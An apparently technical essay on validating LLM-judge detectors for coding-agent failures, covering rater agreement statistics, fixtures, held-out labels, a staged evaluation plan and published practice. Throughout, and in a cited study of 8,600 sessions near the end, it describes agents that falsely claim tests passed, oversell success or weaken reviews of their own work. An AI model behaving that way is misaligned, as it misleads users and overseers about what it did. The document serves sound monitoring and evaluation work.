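Sun and colleagues explain their result in much the same way: voting evens out differences in where individuals draw the line. This explanation assumes that the experts err independently. If two experts skim the same part of a long transcript, or share a strict reading of "grounded", voting will keep the mistake. The other three labels are somewhat reassuring, because the judge's agreement with the majority was close to the experts' agreement with each other, between 0.51 and 0.73.

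Kappa also can't replace sensitivity and specificity as a measure of the detector, because it depends on how common failures are. On Fei and colleagues' 50 runs, the judge's kappa with human raters was 0.75 across the 45 patterns. It caught 80.7% of the labelled failures, and 85.4% of its flags were correct, which implies a specificity of about 96%. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96% would have a kappa of 0.78 if a quarter of the labels were positive, but 0.41 if 2% were. If the agent improved and failures became rarer, a team that tracked only kappa would wrongly conclude that the detector had got worse.

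Labelling mistakes affect all of these measures, and they reduce measured sensitivity most when failures are rare. For example, if 2% of 10,000 runs contain the failure, the rater who catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable runs will correctly flag 180 runs and wrongly flag 98. A perfect detector would flag only the 180 of those 278 runs that contain the failure, so its sensitivity would appear to be 65%. If half of the runs contained the failure, its sensitivity would appear to be 99% with the same rater.

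A detector's measured sensitivity also depends on how a team combines its raters' answers. Shi and colleagues counted a failure as present if at least one annotator had flagged it, because that annotator could point to evidence. In the sample of 200 runs with four shared positives, this rule gives ten failing runs, while requiring both raters to agree gives four. A detector that flags exactly the four shared runs has a sensitivity of 40% under the first rule and 100% under the second. Rereading the six disputed runs is better than relying on either rule, and takes about an hour at ten minutes each.

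### What disagreement can mean

Low agreement may come from a vague definition, from raters who haven't learned it, or from runs that are truly ambiguous. Kappa can be equally low in each case, but the remedies differ, so someone has to read the disputed runs to find the cause.

Li and colleagues attributed their pilot result of 0.3 to 0.4 largely to ambiguous boundaries and different interpretations of fine-grained labels, so they wrote rules for particular boundaries. For instance, if an agent plans to use the wrong tool, that is a planning failure, but if it chooses the right tool and passes malformed arguments, that is an execution failure. Luan and colleagues had similar trouble with stalled work, because an agent that retries a failed search may be stuck or sensibly persistent. Their rule counts repetition only after the log has shown that the current plan can't succeed, and excludes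 one justified retry or a retry with new information.

Shi and colleagues found signs of poor rater training. One panel used "Calculation Mismatch" as a catch-all for any question with a numerical answer, although the definition required the agent to have run a real calculation. Better instructions or practice might fix that. The low agreement in Sun and colleagues' study may have another cause, since an expert had to find every invented value in a long chain of deductions. If experts share a definition but overlook different values, a tool that lists all the claims would help more than a new definition.

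Some disagreement will remain. Suppose an agent reports "all relevant tests pass" after one of 48 tests failed. Two experts might agree on every fact about the run and still disagree about whether the word "relevant" makes the claim acceptable. Forcing a majority vote on such runs makes the labels look more certain than they are. A team can instead make a rule for these cases, or give disputed runs a separate label and report the detector's results with and without them.

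### What agreement can hide

Raters can also agree on the wrong answer. In Luan and colleagues' study, a fourth annotator reviewed each complete run and the labels from three earlier annotators, and could overrule them. The first three had agreed on every point, including the category and location of the failure, for 210 runs, but the fourth changed the labels on 23 of those. Across all 536 runs, the fourth annotator removed 16 constraint violations that the other three had all marked.

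Omissions were more common. The fourth annotator added 123 labels that none of the three raters had given, 86 of them for stalled work. If those 86 are right, all three raters missed stalled work in 16% of the runs, and each of these shared misses counted as agreement. One person made these decisions after seeing the earlier labels, so some may be wrong too. But the pattern suggests that the three raters tended to overlook stalled work, and a detector trained or tuned to match their labels would have learned to overlook it too.

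Repeated revision can also inflate agreement. Fei and colleagues' experts labelled runs independently and then revised the taxonomy, repeating both steps until they reached consensus after five rounds. The description mentions only one sample of 50 runs, so by the last round the experts had probably discussed many of the difficult cases. The rise in agreement to 0.85 may reflect both better definitions and memory of those cases.

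An invented example shows how much agreement could rise just because raters remember their discussions. Two raters label 50 runs, half of them failing, and disagree on 15, which gives a kappa of 0.40. They discuss all 15, then label the same runs again. If they remember what they decided on 12 of them, they will disagree on only three and reach 0.88, even though they might still get 0.40 on new runs.

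The remedy, as with tuning a detector, is to make the final measurement on runs that played no part in the revisions. Li and colleagues did something close to this. Their second annotator practised on a separate set, then labelled 150 GitHub failures and 80 records from the literature without seeing the earlier labels. Agreement was between 0.61 and 0.79, which is lower than 0.85 but better evidence that a new person can apply the definitions. They also kept these results separate from the agreement between a person and a language model. For failure types on GitHub, that agreement was 0.81, compared with only 0.65 between two people. The 0.81 could partly reflect the person's exposure to language-model suggestions, which were among the tools used to propose candidate labels.

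### Using fixtures to test the raters

A team that has built fixtures can also use them to test its raters. It mixes unmarked fixtures into the runs waiting for review and compares each rater's answers with the known answers. Crowdsourcing projects have long used hidden questions like these to find careless workers.

Having raters label the fixtures helps to explain a low kappa. If both raters label the fixtures correctly but disagree on real runs, they probably understand the clear cases and disagree about borderline ones. If one rater misses several plain failures, that person needs more training or time. If both miss the same one, they may share a blind spot, or the fixture may be wrong, so the team should reread it before correcting anyone. Near misses are especially useful for spotting a rater who is applying a different definition from the one the team wrote, such as one who flags an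 agent that openly admits it ran no tests.

A few fixtures can expose only large problems. A rater who catches six of ten planted failures has a 95% interval for sensitivity of about 26% to 88%. Passing is also weak evidence that a rater will catch real failures, because constructed ones tend to be easier to catch. Luan and colleagues' annotators first practised on examples with known labels and still reached only 0.37 on stalled work. A rater may also recognise a fixture by its tidiness and read it more carefully than usual.

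The team must leave the fixtures out when it calculates agreement. Suppose it adds ten failing and ten acceptable fixtures to the 200 runs with four shared positives, and both raters label all 20 correctly. Kappa rises from 0.56 ("moderate") to 0.81 ("almost perfect"), although the raters' labels on the real runs haven't changed.

### Can the detector replace a rater?

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose avoiding fixed thresholds by asking whether a model represents a group of human raters about as well as one of the group's members does.

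The test needs at least three raters who have labelled the same items. Researchers set one rater aside and compare how well that rater and the model match the remaining raters on each item. They then calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the model. The model beats that rater if a significance test shows that its share is higher than the rater's share minus a margin, ε. Researchers repeat this for each rater, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them.

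The margin accounts for a model being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, since experts' time costs more. They recommend labelling about 50 to 100 items.

This test has an advantage over requiring a kappa of 0.8. If competent people often disagree, it doesn't require the model to match all of them, and it compares the model and the person on the same items. But someone still has to choose ε, and that choice is arbitrary. The test is also easier to pass when the raters are poor, and a model that shares their mistakes will do well. A team should therefore check how well the raters agree with each other and how they do on fixtures before trusting a pass.

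Rare failures cause a more serious problem when the test scores each item only as a match or a mismatch. Suppose three raters agree perfectly on 200 runs, four of which contain the failure, and the detector never flags anything. The detector matches the raters on 196 runs, or 98%, while the raters match each other on 100%. This two-point difference is well within a margin of 10 or 20 points, so the useless detector passes against all three raters. If half of the runs contained the failure, it would score 50% and fail. A team evaluating a failure detector this way should run the test separately on failing and acceptable runs, which requires finding several dozen real failures first.

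## How do the checks fit together in a staged evaluation plan?

Fixtures, rater pilots and labelled samples each support a different claim about a detector, and most of these claims depend on earlier ones. For example, 80% sensitivity against human labels means little if the raters couldn't agree on which runs had failed. A team can avoid claiming more than it knows by doing the checks in order and adding one claim after each.

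| Stage | Input | Pass condition | What failure means | Return to | Claim earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read real runs | Random and suspicious runs, read by an expert | New runs stop changing the definition | The definition is vague or covers several failures | More runs | "Our agent sometimes does this" |
| 2. Run fixtures | Constructed failures, clean parents and near misses | The detector gives nearly all the expected verdicts | The detector is broken or a fixture is wrong | The detector or the fixture | "The detector works on known cases" |
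| 3. Pilot the raters | Real runs and at least two raters | Agreement reaches a target set beforehand | The definition, the training or the runs are unclear | The definition, then the fixtures | "Different people can apply our definition" |
| 4. Measure on held-out labels | New real runs, labelled blind | Sensitivity and specificity reach limits set beforehand | Real runs are harder than the fixtures | The detector and fixtures, then new runs | "It catches about this share of real failures" |
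| 5. Estimate rates in use | A random sample of current runs, with labels | The interval is narrow enough for the decision | There are too few labels | More labels | "About this share of our runs fail" |
| 6. Rerun after changes | All fixtures, plus confirmed mistakes | No known case gets worse | The change damaged the detector | The change | "The update broke no known case" |

A team that starts with an imagined failure, such as an agent deleting a database, can't make the first claim. It can only say that it checks for that failure.

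The fixtures (stage 2) come before the pilot (stage 3) mostly because they take minutes to run, while the pilot takes many hours, and they show early on whether the detector works at all. Raters don't need a detector, so the pilot could also come first or run at the same time. If the pilot leads the team to change the definition, they edit the affected fixtures and run them again.

### Where the agreement target belongs

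The agreement target belongs in stage 3 because it is a condition on the raters. It doesn't determine whether a detector passes the fixture stage, where the expected verdicts come from how the runs were built. If two raters disagree about a real run with a half-finished test suite, that doesn't affect whether the detector should flag a constructed run with no tests.

A team can still use a second person to check the fixtures. Anthropic says that two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict on a good evaluation task, and the same standard works for a fixture. If the experts disagree, the team should repair the fixture or remove it. The experts will then agree on every remaining fixture, but only because the team repaired or removed the disputed ones.

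The raters' agreement target also shouldn't apply to the detector. The skills.sh guide uses Cohen's kappa only to compare human annotators, and evaluates the detector by its error rates on each class of run. A detector might reach the raters' target and still miss too many failures for its intended use.

If the raters never reach the target, the team can't measure the detector's sensitivity against their labels. It might split the failure mode into narrower ones, or use the detector only to suggest runs for people to read.

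### The plan with numbers

Suppose a coding agent completes 10,000 runs a month, and its developers want to detect runs in which it claims the tests passed but never ran them. The numbers and thresholds in this example are invented.

An engineer reads 100 random runs and finds the failure in three. The last 30 runs don't change the definition of the failure, so the team moves on. The team can say that the failure happens, but the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 0.6% to 8.5%.

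The team then writes 60 fixtures: 24 failures, their 24 clean parents and 12 near misses. The failures come in four forms and use 12 different wordings for the claim. The team hides 20 of the fixtures from the person who writes the detector. To pass, the detector must correctly classify at least 38 of the 40 open fixtures and at least 18 of the 20 hidden ones.

On the first attempt, the detector gets only 27 of the open fixtures right, because it flags 13 acceptable runs. The logging software has cut off long tool results, including the lines that report passing tests. After the team fixes this, the detector gets 39 of the open fixtures and 19 of the hidden ones right.

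For the pilot, two raters independently label 60 real runs. A random sample of 60 would contain about two failures, so the team selects the runs with a coded search for those whose final reply mentions tests but whose log shows no sign of a completed test suite. About one in four of these runs contains the failure. The team aims for 80% agreement on positives.

Both raters flag 12 runs and disagree on nine others, so their agreement on positives is 73%. In six of those nine, a suite started but hit a time limit. The team adds a rule that a suite counts as run only if it finished, and adds two pairs of fixtures to the open set to test it. The detector gets all four fixtures right. On 60 new runs, both raters flag 15 and disagree on four, so their agreement on positives rises to 88%. Kappa rises from 0.62 to 0.84.

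The raters can now divide the work. They label another 200 runs from the same search, without seeing the detector's verdicts, and find 50 failures. The team has decided that the detector must catch at least 84% of failures, because with about 50 failures this puts the bottom of the 95% interval just above 70%. The detector may also raise false alarms on at most 10% of the acceptable runs, which are harder than usual because the search flagged them all as suspicious.

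| Test | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Open fixtures | 43 of 44 right | 62 of 64 right |
| Hidden fixtures | 19 of 20 right | 19 of 20 right |
| Held-out failures caught | 24 of 50 (48%) | 44 of 50 (88%) |
| Held-out acceptable runs flagged | 6 of 150 (4%) | 9 of 150 (6%) |

The first version passes the fixtures but fails on the human labels. The 95% interval for its sensitivity is about 34% to 63%, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the failure. In 17 of the 26 missed runs, the suite timed out and the agent worked for dozens more steps before claiming success. The time-limit fixtures contained the same failure, but they were only a few steps long.

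The team turns ten of the missed runs into fixtures without shortening them, and makes a clean parent for each. It then changes the prompt so that the judge must list every claim in the final reply and find the tool result that supports it. Because the team has studied the first 200 runs, it needs 200 new ones to measure the revised version. The second column of the table uses the new runs, which also contain 50 failures. The two versions score almost the same on fixtures, but their sensitivity on real failures differs by 40 percentage points.

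Finally, the raters label 500 random runs and find 15 failures. The team can report that about 3% of runs contain the failure (interval about 1.7% to 4.9%). The detector flagged 20 of the 500 runs, and 12 of those contained the failure, so its precision is 60% (interval about 36% to 81%). It missed the other three failures. In two of them, the agent wrote that it had "verified everything end to end," a phrase the coded search would also have missed. The 88% figure therefore applies only to failures that the search can find, and the team should say so when publishing it.

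Reading the runs takes about 207 hours at ten minutes each, and writing the first 60 fixtures takes another 20 hours at 20 minutes each. The time these fixtures save is easy to exaggerate, because the logging fault wouldn't have spoiled blind labels. But without them, the team might have used up the held-out runs in finding the fault, and then needed 33 hours of new labeling. The fixtures may save more time than they take at this stage, but the stronger reason to write them is that the team can reuse them after every change.

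### After every change

A fixture from an old mistake works like a software regression test, which checks that a fault hasn't come back. The team should run the whole set of fixtures whenever it changes the judge's model, the prompt, the parser or the software that prepares the log. Because providers update models without notice, skills.sh advises naming the exact version of the judge's model. The software that serves the model can also affect the results, as it did for Mohammadi's reply-only judge.

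Some verdicts will change by chance. If a judge gets each of 84 fixtures right 98% of the time, it will get one or two wrong on an average run. When a fixture's verdict changes, the team can rerun that fixture five times and investigate if most of the new verdicts are wrong.

Anthropic separates regression tests, which an agent should pass nearly 100% of the time, from capability tests, which should be hard at first and can become regression tests once the agent passes them. Husain and Shankar warn that a team passing all its evaluations probably isn't testing its product hard enough, and suggest that a 70% pass rate may be more informative. A team can follow both pieces of advice by keeping two sets of fixtures. It can block any detector update that fails the regression set, and use the harder set to guide improvements without requiring the detector to pass it.

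Each confirmed detector mistake on a real run, whether a miss or a false alarm, should become a fixture. Because this changes the set of fixtures, the score on them can't be used to track the detector's quality over time. When the team in the example added ten runs that its detector had missed, the old version's score fell even though the detector itself hadn't changed.

Passing the regression set after a change doesn't show that the detector is still as sensitive as before. If only the detector changed, the team can retest it on the stored human-labeled runs with almost no extra work, provided nobody has used those runs for tuning. If the agent changed, people have to label new runs. Husain and Shankar suggest reading 10 to 20 runs a week and at least 100 new ones in each review cycle, which is typically two to four weeks. They also recommend a new round of error analysis after a major change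 or an incident.

### How published practice compares

Three published approaches cover different parts of this plan. They had different purposes, so an omission isn't necessarily a mistake.

| Stage | Anthropic | Husain and Shankar | Study of real coding sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read real runs | Yes | Yes, about 100 | Yes |
| Fixtures | A reference solution for each task | For coded checks | None |
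| Rater pilot | No target | With several raters, but no numerical target | None |
| Held-out labels | Calibration with experts, no numbers | 100 to 200 labels, with a 90% target | A small labelled set, used during revision |
| Rates in use | No method given | Corrected rate with an interval | Share of sessions flagged |
| Reruns | Yes | Yes | Outside its scope |

Anthropic's January 2026 roadmap is mainly about testing agents and covers detectors only as one kind of grader. It recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, such as those in a bug tracker or support queue. A small set is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. The same reasoning applies to a new detector, whose first faults are often large, but it doesn't show that 20 to 50 cases are enough to estimate an error rate.

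Like *ProbeAgent*, the roadmap recommends a reference solution for each task. It also recommends balanced cases. Anthropic tested Claude's web search on both questions that needed a search and questions Claude should answer from memory, because testing only the first kind could have produced a model that searches for almost everything. Similarly, a detector tested only on failures can end up flagging almost everything.

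Faulty graders can understate an agent's performance. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where one grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed several problems and used a less restrictive setup for the agent. A fixture with a correctly rounded answer would have exposed the rounding fault.

The roadmap is less specific about human judgement. It says to calibrate language-model graders closely with experts, then use human review only occasionally once the system is robust, but it doesn't say how many labels this takes or how much disagreement is acceptable. It also advises letting a grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence. A team that allows this needs some fixtures for which "Unknown" is the right answer, and should count an "Unknown" on a failing run as a miss unless a person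 will read that run.

In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) recommend that a person annotate at least the first 30 runs without a model's suggestions. They recommend cases that cover the logic of a coded check, which amount to a set of fixtures, and 100 to 200 labelled examples of each failure mode for a language-model judge.

The current FAQ, *AI Evals*, recommends 30 to 50 passing and 30 to 50 failing examples in both the development set and the test set, when possible. The skills.sh guide, which the same writers announced in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (2026), applies that range to the two sets combined. If the test set gets 45% of the labels, a team needs at least 134 labels to have 30 of each kind in it, so 100 labels can meet only the guide's recommendation.

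If a judge can't reach the 90% target, the skills.sh guide accepts true-positive and true-negative rates above 80%. The guide counts a passing run as positive, so its true-negative rate is the same as a failure detector's sensitivity. If progress stalls, the guide suggests using a stronger model, splitting the criterion into smaller checks or re-examining the labels.

These thresholds are reasonable for common failures but too loose for rare ones. If 2% of runs contain the failure, only about one in 13 flags from a detector with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity is correct. If both are 90%, about one in six is correct. A team that expects people to read every flag should therefore set the specificity target from the number of false alarms they can handle.

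Husain and Shankar's guidance for judges has no separate fixture stage and usually no rater pilot. They prefer to have one trusted expert label the runs. If that isn't possible, two people label 20 to 50 runs independently and resolve their disagreements before the team continues. This is close to stage 3, but it sets no target for agreement, so the team has to decide afterwards whether the disagreement was acceptable.

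The third approach comes from a 2026 study of misaligned behaviour in 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, taken from the researchers' own work and from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions by open-source developers. The researchers looked for agents that oversold their success and for agents that weakened a review or test of their own work. They reported severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe weakening of oversight in 1.9%.

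The researchers read sessions, chose the two behaviours and had Claude Fable expand a description of each into a detailed rubric, which they edited by hand. Whenever an agent claims that tests pass, as in the running example, the overselling rubric requires the judge to search the log for a test run and treat the claim as unsupported if there is none. The judge, Claude Opus 5, also marks close calls, where repeated judgments would probably split.

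The researchers refined the rubrics by running them on 100 random sessions, checking cases the judge flagged as severe and comparing its verdicts with a small hand-labelled set. After several rounds, they had GPT-5.6 Sol write the best case against each severe flag and decide whether to overturn it. They then read the disagreements and revised the rubrics again.

This procedure suits the researchers' stated aim of avoiding false alarms in severe cases well. It does much less to find missed cases, because the verifier receives only flagged sessions. At a rate of 1.8%, 100 random sessions would contain about two severe cases of overselling, with a 16% chance of containing none. The method doesn't measure sensitivity on held-out labels, so the published rates are best read as the share of sessions in which the judge found a severe case.

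The researchers found omissions harder to detect because the judge has to check the whole log. An example is an agent that calls its code ready to merge without having started a required review. The team could have used fixtures to test, with little effort, whether the judge catches omissions. Each rubric contains three worked examples, including one of acceptable behaviour, and the team could have built similar runs with the required review removed. The runs would have to be new, because a judge may recognise an example that is in its prompt.

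### Detectors tuned to their fixtures

A team that revises its detector until it passes a set of fixtures may end up with a detector that works only on those fixtures. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* makes the related argument that artificial defects tend to be more exaggerated or more subtle than real ones, so an evaluator tuned to them may miss the failures that affect users.

Hidden fixtures reveal part of this problem. The team should assign fixtures to the open and hidden sets at random, but keep each failure in the same set as its clean parent, and keep runs with the same wording together. Suppose a detector gets 39 of 40 open fixtures right and 13 of 20 hidden ones. If the fixtures were independent, only about 1 in 800 random splits would produce a gap this large in the same direction, so the team has probably tuned the detector to the open set.

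The person revising the detector should learn only whether it passed the hidden set, and should test against that set rarely, because even a total score reveals information about the set after enough attempts. Once somebody reads the hidden failures to diagnose a problem, the team has to move those fixtures to the open set and write replacements. Varying the wording of the fixtures also prevents a detector from passing by matching a phrase such as "all tests pass."

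Neither precaution helps if all the fixtures share the same artificial feature. Mohammadi's rule requiring tool calls in an exact order would have passed any number of hidden fixtures made with the same script, and the rule's fault showed up only in the agent's own runs. So the objection is a good reason not to publish a fixture score as evidence of accuracy, but not a reason to skip fixtures if stage 4 follows.

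### What a small team can leave out

The worked plan takes more than 225 hours, which is too much for a small team with many failure modes. Husain and Shankar would first ask whether the team needs the detector. They recommend fixing obvious gaps in the agent's prompt and using coded checks where possible. They would save language-model judges for problems that persist, because a judge needs more than 100 labels and weekly maintenance.

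If the team still needs a judge, it can shrink most of the stages, provided that it also gives up the claims they support.

The team can read 30 runs instead of 100 in the first stage, which takes five hours. It then can't claim to know the main ways its agent fails, because a failure that occurs in 2% of runs has a 55% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 30.

The fixture stage can shrink to about ten runs and three or four hours of work. It is the last stage to drop because it takes so little time, and even a small set exposes a detector that flags everything or nothing. But with so few runs, the team will know less about how the detector handles different forms of the failure.

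A team with only one expert can't run a rater pilot. Its results then describe agreement with that person, and it can't claim that others would apply the definition the same way. The expert could label the same 30 runs twice, a few weeks apart, which would show whether their labels are consistent but not whether they read the definition in an unusual way.

The team can reduce the held-out sample to 20 failures if it only needs to know whether the detector is very bad. If it skips this sample entirely, it can't report a sensitivity, because it doesn't know how many failures the detector missed. It can still measure precision by having someone read every flag, which takes little time when flags are rare. It could then report, for example, that 12 of the last 20 flags were right.

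Without a random sample of labelled runs, the team can't estimate how often its agent fails. This may be acceptable for an internal tool that suggests runs to read, but a company that tells customers its agent makes false claims in fewer than 1% of runs needs the sample. Even if reviewers spend 50 hours reading 300 random runs and find no failures, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 1.2%, slightly too high to support the company's statement.
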